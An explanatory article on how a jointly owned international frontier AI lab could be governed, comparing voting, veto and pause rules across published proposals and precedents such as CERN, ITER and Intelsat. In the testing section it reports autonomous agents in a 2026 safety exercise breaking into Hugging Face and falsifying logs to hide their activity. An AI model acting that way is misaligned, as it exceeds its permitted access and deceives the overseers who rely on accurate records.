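# How a joint international AI lab would be governed: membership, voting and decision rights

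## What is a joint AI lab, and what would its members have to decide together?

A joint AI lab is a project in which several states together fund, own and direct the development of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The idea borrows from earlier efforts by governments to pool expensive or dangerous technology. These include CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory; ITER, the fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France; and the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 to take charge of dangerous nuclear activities worldwide but which was never created. Before research can start, the member states have to settle who votes, how many votes each has, who can block a decision, and which decisions they leave to the managers.

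### What a joint lab is not

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates the jobs international bodies could do for AI into research, development and distribution, which include building frontier models, and rulemaking and enforcement. A regulator makes rules for models that others build, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for airlines it does not own. An inspection agency checks whether others follow the rules, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. Most AI diplomacy in late 2026 concerned rules of this kind. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). When BetaKit (2026) published *Government of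 Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six governments and ten AI companies had signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", but the United States and China had not. The call commits the companies to some independent testing, to early warnings and to shutting systems down when things go wrong.

The difference matters when members vote and fail to agree. If a regulator's members can't agree on a new rule, companies carry on under the old ones, but a deadlock in a joint lab leaves the members' own chips idle or their model still training, depending on the founding treaty.

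A research network is a third type of institution. Ho and colleagues describe an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing resources and access to advanced models so that they could work on reducing risks, and they compare it to CERN and ITER. Other writers use the CERN comparison for a lab that builds frontier models itself, so "CERN for AI" can mean either. The closest thing to a joint lab in Ho and colleagues' scheme is the "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would develop and distribute cutting-edge systems, partly for the benefit of poorer societies. They were cautious about this idea, rating "develop frontier AI" a "maybe" on three of their four aims (spreading beneficial technology, safe development and managing geopolitical risk) and a "no" on the fourth, harmonising regulation.

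### How things stand in December 2026

No lab jointly owned by several governments trains frontier models. CERN has partnered with the French company Mistral, but to build models for physics, as Reuters reported in *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026). On 2 December seven European states and the European Commission launched a non-profit research lab, the European Future AI Initiative, which the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents as looking beyond large language models. The United States and China have no shared project. In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews's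 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, and he described the channel as something they had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent reported a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained it. In the same week Washington tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September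 results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026).

### From training run to release

A model consists of its weights, a set of numbers that can run into the trillions, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pre-training, engineers feed the model enormous amounts of text and code, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly after each batch so that the model gets a little better at predicting the next fragment. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. These chips and the data centres that house them are called compute. Someone must approve a run before it starts, because its chips cannot be used for another run at the same time, and its size largely determines both its cost and the finished model's abilities.

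During a training run, engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and test them. Each checkpoint is a chance to continue the run, change it or pause it. A pause delays the run and leaves chips idle, but engineers can resume from the last checkpoint.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text and does little else on request. Developers then post-train it, rewarding the answers they want, so that it learns to follow instructions. They need a standard for which answers to reward, and many now write one down in a model specification, which sets out how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. A company can treat this partly as product design, but for a group of states it is closer to a constitutional question. Members would have to decide, for example, whether the model should help one member's army, and whether it should refuse a member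 government's request that another member finds abhorrent. An understanding of the kind Bessent described, with a human in every military decision, would affect a model only once it was written into this document in words precise enough to train on.

The members would next have to agree on testing. Ho and colleagues list the protocols a careful developer might use: risk assessments before training or deployment, safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights, and monitoring after release. Testing can itself be dangerous. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. So someone has to approve the conditions of a test as well as judge its result.

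The lab's own staff usually get a new model first, for writing code and for research. This approval is easy to overlook because the model has not left the lab, but the model may already have access to the lab's computers and may already be speeding up work on its successor. When the lab deploys a model to the public, outsiders send requests over a network and the weights stay on the lab's machines, so the lab can watch for abuse, correct faults or withdraw the model. If the lab releases the weights, anyone who has them can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the lab cannot recall the copies.

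The members of a joint lab would therefore face at least ten recurring decisions, seven about models and three about the organisation.

| Decision | When it arises | Can the members undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | When compute is free and a plan is ready | Yes, but the chip time already used is lost |
| Continue the run | At each checkpoint | Yes, at the next checkpoint |
| Pause a run or a model in use | Possibly within hours of a bad test | Yes |
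| Allow internal use | After the first tests | Mostly; work the model has already done remains |
| Deploy to outsiders | After full testing | Partly; the lab can withdraw access but not past effects |
| Release the weights | Rarely, and seldom in a hurry | No |
| Set the model specification | Before post-training and at each revision | Yes, with retraining |
| Approve the budget | Yearly, perhaps with multi-year commitments | Partly; contracts for chips and power run for years |
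| Admit a member | On application | With difficulty |
| Appoint the director | Every few years | Yes, if the rules provide for dismissal |

Most of the lab's urgent decisions are reversible. A pause may be needed overnight, but members can easily lift it later. A release of model weights can never be undone, and it can nearly always wait a month. It would be odd to decide both under the same voting rule.

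### The bodies and the vocabulary of voting

Most international organisations that run something divide the work between member states and managers, and a joint lab would presumably do the same. Here, "the council" means the body in which member states vote, whatever its statute calls it. The council appoints a director, who heads the management. A separate safety authority judges whether training or deployment is safe enough, though designers disagree about whether it should only advise or also be able to stop them. Reserved decisions, such as releasing weights, are those only the council may take, while delegated decisions, such as which engineers to hire, are those the management may take without asking.

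In an imaginary joint lab, five states, A to E, hold 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 votes, 100 in all. This is weighted voting, because the states have different numbers of votes. The quota is the number of votes needed to pass a decision. With a quota of 51, A and B can pass a motion by themselves, since they have 60 votes. A supermajority is a quota higher than a simple majority. If the quota is two thirds, or 67 votes, A and B need a third state. A double majority requires a number of states as well as a share of votes. If a motion needs 51 votes and three states, A and B have enough votes but still need a third state.

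Raising the quota also changes who can block a decision. With a quota of 67, A has a veto, the power to stop a decision alone, because B, C, D and E have only 60 votes between them. B and C can also jointly stop a motion, since the other three have only 65 votes. They form a blocking minority, a group that can stop a motion together but not if any member drops out. With a quota of 51, A has no veto, because the other four can outvote it.

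Members with different numbers of votes can have the same influence. At a quota of 51, B's 20 votes give it the same influence as C's 15 give C. A can pass a proposal with any one of B, C or D, but without A, the other four must all agree. A voting power index measures this influence by counting how often a member's vote changes the outcome.

The last two terms concern what happens without a vote. The default outcome is what happens if the council makes no decision, such as a run stopping at the next checkpoint. A trigger is an event or measurement, fixed in advance, that starts a pause automatically. Negotiators over the US-China incident channel face a similar problem in deciding what each side must report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely threshold for notifying the other government is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or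 other internet resources. A joint lab could use the same event as a trigger, though its members would first have to agree on how to detect it.

### Speed, safety and acceptance

The lab's rules have to meet conflicting demands. The lab has to be quick, because a training run uses up chip time every day and rival developers keep working between council meetings. It also has to be safe, so somebody must be able to stop a run that the managers want to finish. And the members have to accept the arrangement. A state that pays its share and loses every vote has little reason to stay, and a state that expects this will not join.

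The five-member lab shows how these demands conflict. A quota of 51 allows fast decisions, but A and B could outvote C, D and E on every run. With a quota of 67, A needs at least two partners, which is slower and probably more acceptable to the smaller states, but A also gains a veto. Whether the higher quota makes the lab safer depends on whether 67 votes are needed to continue a run or to pause it. If a run stops at each checkpoint unless 67 votes renew it, A can halt it alone, and so can B and C together. If the run continues unless 67 votes pause it, A can keep it going even when the other four members all want to pause.

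One option is to have members vote on fewer things. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, examines how governments might jointly build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Its central proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States would run the project from day to day, and the other members would have meaningful influence over a relatively small number of decisions. Forethought argues that this makes the project more feasible and less likely to become bureaucratic, while keeping most of the benefits of an international one. It describes the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

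The bargain works only if other governments will pay for a lab while having no say in its day-to-day decisions, and if the drafters can tell in advance which decisions will matter. The second condition may be harder to meet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a safety exercise, and a founding treaty would leave details like the conditions of a test to the managers.

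## How do the published proposals divide votes, vetoes and safety powers?

So far, the rules of a joint AI lab exist only in proposals by researchers and think tanks. Some include percentages and draft treaty clauses, while others are only a few paragraphs on who would probably be in charge. The proposals differ most on how much the United States should control, and they contain much less about who could stop a training run.

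### An American majority

The plan modelled on Intelsat is the most specific. The philosopher William MacAskill sets it out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), with a draft treaty in the appendix. Five of its nine founding members (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes alliance and already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is even more important to that supply, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. He does not propose China as a founder because he presumes the US would refuse.

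Members would buy equity in the project, and their votes would depend on how much they held. The US would hold 52% and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have agreed to stop training frontier models of their own. Half of that would be split equally and half by population. Outsiders could buy the remaining 23% in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs. Companies could buy shares and earn profits, but only countries would vote.

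Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could take them alone, as MacAskill intends. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty lists them:

- which company or companies to hire to develop the AI
- limits on the model specification, for example that the AI must not be loyal to one country or person
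- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- whether to turn away an applicant that is willing to pay and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

The list does not include starting or pausing a training run. This is odd, because MacAskill wants the project to have a lead over its rivals partly so that it can slow down, and he thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Yet the US could vote down any pause by itself. The other founders would have two ways around this. First, two thirds of the votes would have to approve a "responsible scaling policy", a document that normally ties further development to safety measures. MacAskill does not describe its contents, but a strict policy could fix in advance when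 a run must stop. Second, the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres, though he presents these as a defence against an American takeover rather than as a routine safety measure.

The same gap affects projects outside the lab. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of the computation used in training) unless the project approved. These approvals are not on the list either, so unless they count as enforcement, the US could grant or refuse them alone, including for American companies.

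### Two versions of the same rule

The main text of Forethought's plan requires two thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty in its appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. The difference would change who has a veto, but it is probably a slip, because MacAskill presents the appendix as a more detailed version of the same proposal.

The US would have 52 of 100 votes and would need about 15 more to deploy a model. The other eight founders hold 15 between them, but later buyers could hold up to 23. Under the draft treaty, the US could therefore deploy a model with those buyers' support even if all eight other founders objected. Under the main text, it would need the support of five of the eight, and any four founders could block deployment. MacAskill wants the founders to check American power, but they would hardly do so under the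 draft treaty. The treaty text also omits the kill switches and the plan to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders.

Neither version has a rule for counting shares that nobody can vote. The 23% would be unsold at first, and any part that companies bought would never carry votes. MacAskill gives the US 52% of the votes, so he presumably means to count every share. But if a treaty counted only the votes that countries could cast, the US would start with 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds mark alone. He also leaves unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes. If it didn't, the US share would be higher still.

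A smaller problem is that a founder could lack a seat on the board of governors, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have one. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, each would have almost 2%. If they split it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have a fraction of 1% and no seat, even though its agreement would count towards the six.

MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong and does not currently plan to take the research further. He worries that the arrangement would be so unusual that nobody can be confident how it would work, that an international project might make worse decisions, and that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He concedes that the founding group is unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as possibly the only feasible option. The draft treaty is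 interim, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives a reason for a time limit, arguing that the first AGI project could turn into a world government.

### Allies without votes

The researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a similar but less formal division of power in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He describes a partnership between the US, its allies and private companies. The allies would include the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and some European states, and Taiwan would be among the investors from the beginning.

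Belfield considers three voting systems. The first would require all members to agree, which he says is how the UN Security Council works, though only its five permanent members have vetoes. The second would give each member one vote and decide by simple majority. The third would allocate votes partly in proportion to members' contributions, as the International Monetary Fund does. He thinks each system risks either gridlock or the US being outvoted, so he expects Washington to reject all three. The US would instead make the decisions and notify or consult the other members. His account is mainly a prediction about what the US would accept.

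The allies would still have some influence. They could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections afterwards and leave if the others ignored them. Belfield thinks the US would have to keep most participants broadly supportive because it needs their resources. The Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC are critical to making advanced chips, and other allies have cheap energy or AI researchers. The project would also grow in stages, starting with a pilot and then building a new cluster of chips every one or two years, so the allies could decide each time whether to fund the next cluster.

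The strength of this threat depends on what an ally could do after leaving. Belfield imagines the allies starting a project without the US, but he calls it very much a second-best option, partly because the East Asian members depend on the US for their defence. The threat is weaker still because the data centres would probably be in the US, guarded by American security agencies. An ally that left could therefore withhold chips and money from the next model but could do little about the current one.

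The pilot would include risk assessments and testing before, during and after training, and a separate international agency might oversee the partnership. Belfield does not give anyone inside the project the power to overrule the US government on safety. He compares an allied project with a private one and a purely American one, and ranks the allied project first for safety, legitimacy and peacefulness, second for security and last for feasibility. He calls this a contribution to the debate and does not try to settle it.

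### Experts who advise and audit

In the European design, no single state has a majority. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes that the first members be the states of the European Union and the European Economic Area and a few trusted partners, such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Each would send a political representative to the council. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer politicians to scientists because AI is already a political matter, and they think a board that appeared neutral would only invite covert influence.

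Votes could be "partly weighted" by investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The weight given to investment and the size of the supermajority are both open questions. For strategic changes, such as a new policy on admitting members, the authors suggest requiring a supermajority of all members and another of the founders. The founders would negotiate the exact threshold.

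The European Commission might have an extra seat as a tie-breaker. This would matter only for decisions by simple majority, since a tied vote on a major decision fails anyway. A bigger question, which the authors do not discuss, is whether the Commission should get any other votes. The lab would cost an estimated €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, and the EU budget is one of the main funding sources they list. If votes partly follow investment, the Commission could claim a large share of them.

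The council would appoint the Executive Director and could replace them. The director would choose and dismiss the heads of research, infrastructure, security and operations, and would make the final decisions on the lab's daily work. The council would receive a report every three months. The proposal cites the European Space Agency as a model. There, a council of member states sets the strategy and the Director General runs the organisation. The proposal also warns of political interference, because countries that could influence which programmes got money might favour projects that helped their own industries.

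Two boards of independent experts would report to the council. The Mission Alignment Board would audit how well the lab kept to its purpose and publish parts of its findings, which management could not edit. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to expand programmes and how widely to share models. It would also help write the lab's safety framework and would audit how well the lab followed it. The framework would require stricter precautions once a model passed certain capability levels.

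Neither board has an explicit veto. The council would approve major decisions on scaling and release "proposed by" the Scaling and Deployment Board, so the board could block a release by not proposing it if nobody else could make such proposals. Petropoulos and colleagues probably do not intend it to have this power, because they also call its recommendations advisory. The board would enforce the safety framework together with the Director of Security, whom the Executive Director could dismiss. In a dispute over an unsafe model, the experts' main recourse would therefore be an unfavourable report to the council.

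The Mission Alignment Board would also write a plan, subject to the council's approval, for changing the lab's rules. The plan would specify which checks to add when models reached particular levels of capability, so that members would not have to invent them under pressure. MacAskill deals with the same problem by putting an end date on his treaty.

### A company under a host government

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that governments, funds and individuals around the world buy shares in one or more AI companies. His main example is a single company with its headquarters in the US. States would influence it by voting their shares, as other investors do, rather than through a council. He suggests that a foreign country and its citizens might own up to some high limit, such as 20%.

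Bostrom's proposal would divide shares into classes with different voting power, for example one vote for each class A share, 10 for class B and 1,000 for class C. Anyone could buy class A, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and key parties might receive class C as founders. With these numbers, a limit on ownership would do little to limit control. A foreign wealth fund with 20% of the company in class A shares would have only a fifth as many votes as a founder with 0.1% in class C. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely.

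The US government could block decisions without owning any shares. It could ban an unsafe product, or stop work on more advanced models until the company met certain standards. Other governments could do this only in their own markets. In return, the US would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries and remote kill switches to make the promise more believable.

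Safety therefore depends on the host government and on the company's management, with a stronger board than most companies have. Bostrom accepts this partly because he expects events to move too fast for ordinary regulation. He compares it to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field. He says effective oversight may require the government to place officials inside the company or create a board to monitor it continuously.

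Bostrom calls the model "very imperfect" and prefers it only tentatively. People in poor countries would have very little influence over the company, and rival powers might build their own AI even if they owned shares. He also acknowledges that China might be more willing to close its own projects in favor of an intergovernmental lab than an American company. He intends the model for the period before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and expects governance to need deeper changes after that.

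### Proof of safety and two national vetoes

Under all these plans the lab may build unless someone stops it. By contrast, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would have the lab stop building if it could not prove its models were safe, and wait for new evidence. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else. The suggested threshold is 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The lab would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, then slowly make them more capable.

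This makes stopping the default outcome, so whoever judges the proof would have more power than anyone else in the lab. The proposal describes the consortium as exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collectively supported, but these characteristics don't determine who the judge would be or how members would vote. *Taking control* (2023), another account of the same consortium, has development go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" have found it safe and beneficial. That could mean two leaders or nearly two hundred, and the experts might disagree with them.

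Hausenloy and colleagues expect a "safety tax", meaning that safer systems would take longer to build or be less capable. They also think a single secretive lab might slow safety research, and mention a network of fewer than ten labs as an alternative. To protect secrets, they would let many states join the worldwide ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. They do not address whether the ban is politically feasible.

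*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most complete decision rules of the published proposals, though it would not create a lab. It is a draft treaty to hold back AI development, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Its Executive Council would begin with two members, the US and China. Both would have to agree to any new measure, and without agreement nothing would change. Each could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert agency.

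The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior written approval from on-site inspectors from both countries. If monitoring then showed worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body could order a pause. However, the draft does not exempt pause orders from the veto, so, read literally, it would let a single government cancel a pause.

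The same applies to emergency powers. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, could change the training limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so either government could end it by withholding approval. The Director-General would serve for four years, renewable once, and the council could recall them earlier, presumably only if both governments agreed.

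The authors chose a small council because a smaller group can change the rules faster. They describe their numerical limits as guesses and say the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. They also accept that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, could expose sensitive information and might make some kinds of authoritarian control easier.

A joint lab could eventually follow from such a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a cautious, globally monitored development project as one of the conditions for ending the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) takes up this idea and assumes that the old limits would still apply to everyone outside the project. It warns that the project might need more international coordination than states have ever achieved and could become powerful compared with any one of its members.

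Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues argued in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025) that a partnership of middle-sized states, which they call "bridge powers", could build frontier models. Their summary describes such a partnership as essential to those states' sovereignty and security. Other 2026 proposals concern oversight of companies. OpenAI supported a US-led governance body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a July proposal for an international AI forum left open the question of enforcement.

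### The designs side by side

| Design | Members | Vote rule | Who can block | Who decides to train, pause and deploy | Safety body | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | US and eight allies; others can buy in | By equity, US 52%; major decisions need two thirds of votes and, in the main text, of founders | US; also any four founders on major decisions, in the main text | Train and pause: US majority. Deploy: major decision | None named; two thirds of votes approve a scaling policy | None named; a contracted company builds the AI |
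| Belfield: allied partnership | US, allies and companies | None; US consults the others | US; allies can only withdraw | US government | Possibly an outside international agency | Not named; perhaps a lead contractor |
| Petropoulos and colleagues: CERN for AI | EU and EEA states, UK, Switzerland, Canada | Partly by investment; weighted supermajority for major decisions | Depends on thresholds still to negotiate | Council approves major scaling and release; director handles daily work; no explicit rule for a pause | Two expert boards that advise and audit | Executive Director, whom the council appoints |
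| Bostrom: open global investment | Any investor, perhaps with a 20% limit per foreign country | By share class, for example 1, 10 or 1,000 votes | Host government | Company, within the host government's rules | Host government's regulators | Company management |
| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | All states that sign | Not among the four core characteristics | Not clear | Lab builds only what it can prove safe | Judge of the proof not named | Not among the four core characteristics |
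| Scher and colleagues: treaty without a lab | All states that sign; US and China on the council | Consensus of the council | US or China | Both countries' inspectors approve monitored runs; technical body can order a pause | Coalition Technical Body | Director-General, four years, renewable once |

### What the authors leave open

The table has few clear entries for pausing. Scher and colleagues name a body that can order a pause, but their proposed treaty does not create a lab. In the plans that do, readers usually have to infer who can order a pause from who holds the other powers.

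"Deploy" is also vague. Members in MacAskill's proposal would vote on when to deploy a model, but he does not say whether this includes use by the project's own staff. If it does not, the US could let a new model work on its successor without a vote. *Building CERN for AI* does not mention internal use among its council's powers either. Neither text gives the council a say over the conditions of safety tests.

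The proposals mostly describe how a motion passes, not what happens when it fails. For example, MacAskill's draft treaty does not settle what the contractor would do if members could not reach the two-thirds majority needed to set the model specification's limits. The contractor might train the model without limits, use an earlier version or wait.

It also has no director for the members to appoint. One or more companies would develop the AI, and choosing them is a major decision. If replacing a company is also a major decision, it would take two thirds of the votes, which is more than starting a training run would need. The US, with 52% of the votes, could then block a replacement even if every other member supported it.

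## Should votes follow money, population or equality among states?

In MacAskill's plan, votes follow equity, which gives the United States a majority. A lab could instead give every member one vote or allocate votes by population. The argument for equal votes is that each state has agreed to be bound by the others' decisions, for votes by contribution that it is paying, and for votes by population that its people have to live with the results.

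### Equal votes

A government that joins an organisation with binding votes accepts that other governments may overrule it. Early international organisations avoided this by requiring unanimity. The technical unions of the nineteenth century, which dealt with matters such as post and telegraphs, moved to majority voting because unanimity was impractical and their remit was narrow enough that losing a vote did little harm. Giving each state one vote removes the veto but keeps the equality that states had under unanimity. The argument for equal votes is stronger for an AI lab than for a postal union. MacAskill and others propose that members promise not to train frontier models of their own, and a small state would give up as much freedom by that promise as a large one, whatever each pays.

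CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, gives each member state one vote. Members pay very different amounts because contributions depend on national income, on a scale the council resets every three years. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the states present and voting, and the budget needs two thirds of them. New accelerator programmes, the scale of contributions and the appointment or dismissal of a director need two thirds of all member states. Admitting a new member requires unanimity. In a council of 24 states, where 13 are a quorum, seven votes could settle a routine matter, but a new accelerator programme would need 16, so an absence would in effect be a vote against it.

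Several clauses make equal voting more acceptable to the states that pay most. The council may cap the percentage that any one state has to pay towards a programme, and once a cap exists, any state in the programme can stop the council from changing it. States pay only for the programmes they choose to join and generally vote only on those. A decision about a programme that needs two thirds of all members also needs two thirds of the programme's participants, so states that do not pay for a machine cannot decide its future by themselves. A state that falls about two years behind with its payments loses its vote, unless the council accepts that the cause was beyond the state's control.

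CERN's members also risk little when they lose a vote. The convention excludes military work and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them available, so outvoted members still have access to them. A lab that kept a frontier model's weights secret could not give its largest funder the same assurance.

The main objection to giving each state one vote is that it gives each person in a small state more voting power than each person in a large one. The five least populous of MacAskill's nine founding countries (South Korea, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand) have less than a fifth of the group's population but would hold a majority of the votes.

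### Votes by contribution

If votes ignore money, members that pay little can vote for expensive projects that others mostly pay for. Weighting votes by contribution removes that temptation and gives states a reason to contribute more. It may also be the only way to get the largest contributor to join.

ITER ties votes to contributions only loosely. Its founding agreement, annexed to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires vote weights to reflect contributions, but the weights apply only when members have tried and failed to reach consensus. Many matters need unanimity, including the choice of director, the total budget, the division of costs, the admission of members and the weighting system.

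The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) gives the weights in the draft voting rules. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, represents the EU.

| Member | Share of construction costs | Votes during construction | Share of operating costs | Votes during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 45.5% | 3 of 9 | 34% | 6 of 20 |
| Japan and the US, each | 9.1% | 1 of 9 | 13% | 3 of 20 |
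| China, India, South Korea and Russia, each | 9.1% | 1 of 9 | 10% | 2 of 20 |

During construction, Euratom has three times as many votes as any other member, but that is only a third of the votes, while it pays nearly half the costs. A motion needs six votes, so the other members can pass one without Euratom if they all agree. During operation, a motion needs 11 votes from at least four members. Euratom, Japan and the US have 12 votes between them but would still have to persuade a fourth member. Euratom and the US would pay 47% of the operating costs, yet the other five members have just enough votes to pass a motion without them.

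Euratom has one special veto because it hosts the reactor. Decisions about public health, safety, licensing and environmental protection need its agreement, since the reactor has to comply with French law. Japan, which had competed to host the reactor, accepted compensation that didn't include extra votes. Europe agreed to support a Japanese candidate for director, give Japan some of its manufacturing work and help fund research in Japan.

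Intelsat gave its largest member, the US, a majority of the votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how members invested capital and received votes according to their use of the satellite system. The founders first estimated use from international telephone traffic and long-distance domestic calls, and including domestic calls helped the US because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the US started with 60.1% of the votes. Later members could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion as they joined. Forethought says this kept the US above 50.5%, but 60.1% reduced by 17% is 49.9%, so one of its figures is probably slightly off.

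At Intelsat, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% together, so at least one European state had to agree. If members had not agreed after 60 days on the budget, contracts, launches or satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could meet without Europe. The US had insisted on including them in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. In practice, Intelsat took most decisions unanimously.

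European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. They accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40% no matter how much the US used the system, and ended the right of COMSAT, an American company, to manage it. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, alongside a weighted meeting of investors. The US had reason to make this promise because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought points out that a country expecting its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make the same trade.

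### Votes by population

The argument for allocating votes by population is that the lab's models could change people's job market or help someone build a weapon to use against them, regardless of who paid for the chips, and a Dutch citizen has no better claim to protection than an Indian one. But governments would cast the votes, including governments that their people did not choose, and people in countries outside the lab would have no votes.

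If votes followed population, each country's share would also depend largely on which countries joined. At current populations, the US would have about 45% of the votes among MacAskill's nine founders. If India joined, it would have about two thirds and the US about 15%. This may be why MacAskill allocates only 5% of the shares by population.

The Council of the European Union, where ministers vote on EU laws, combines population with equality. A proposal usually passes if at least 55% of member states, currently 15 of 27, support it and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy have close to half the population between them, but they cannot block a proposal on their own because a blocking minority must include at least four states. If a proposal does not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, it needs the support of 72%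 of states, with the same population requirement. Decisions on taxation and most foreign policy must be unanimous.

EuroHPC, the EU's joint programme for buying supercomputers, uses all three principles. Under its 2021 statutes, the EU, represented by the Commission, has half the votes and must cast them as a block. The participating states have the other half, which they divide differently depending on the decision.

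| Decision | How the states divide their half | What a motion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership, administrative budget, director | Equally | The Union and half of the states' votes |
| Strategy for buying machines, choice of host | Among EU members only | The Union and 55% of those states, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a machine, or its sale | By contribution to that machine | 75% of all votes |
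| Research programme | Equally in one vote, then as for buying strategy in another | The Union and 55% of the states' votes, then the 55% and 65% test |

Under EuroHPC's rules, the European Union can block any decision but cannot pass one alone. The rule for individual machines favours whoever pays for them. The states' share of a machine's cost comes from the country or group of countries hosting it, so a single host that covered the whole share would hold all of the states' votes, which are 50% of the total. That host and the Union would then decide whether to sell the machine. EuroHPC is the closest of these bodies to a joint AI lab in what it buys, and it uses different voting principles for different kinds of decision. Its members therefore have to agree in advance which kind of decision they are taking, and an AI lab would have borderline cases. Selling a machine is clearly a decision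 about property, but lending it to the lab's military users for six months is a decision about both property and policy.

### Research on voting rules

Most research on voting rules examines why states chose them. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes describe the basic trade-off in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014). Requiring a larger share of votes makes decisions harder to reach but lowers the risk that a majority will exploit the other states. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure either effect.

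*Balancing Design Objectives* (Daniel Blake and Autumn Lockwood Payton, 2015) compares the founding rules of roughly 300 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to choose unanimity. Whether the founders were democracies made no significant difference. A joint AI lab with few members and military uses would therefore be a likely candidate for unanimity if its founders followed precedent. But the data show only which rules founders accepted, not whether the organisations then worked well or whether members kept their promises.

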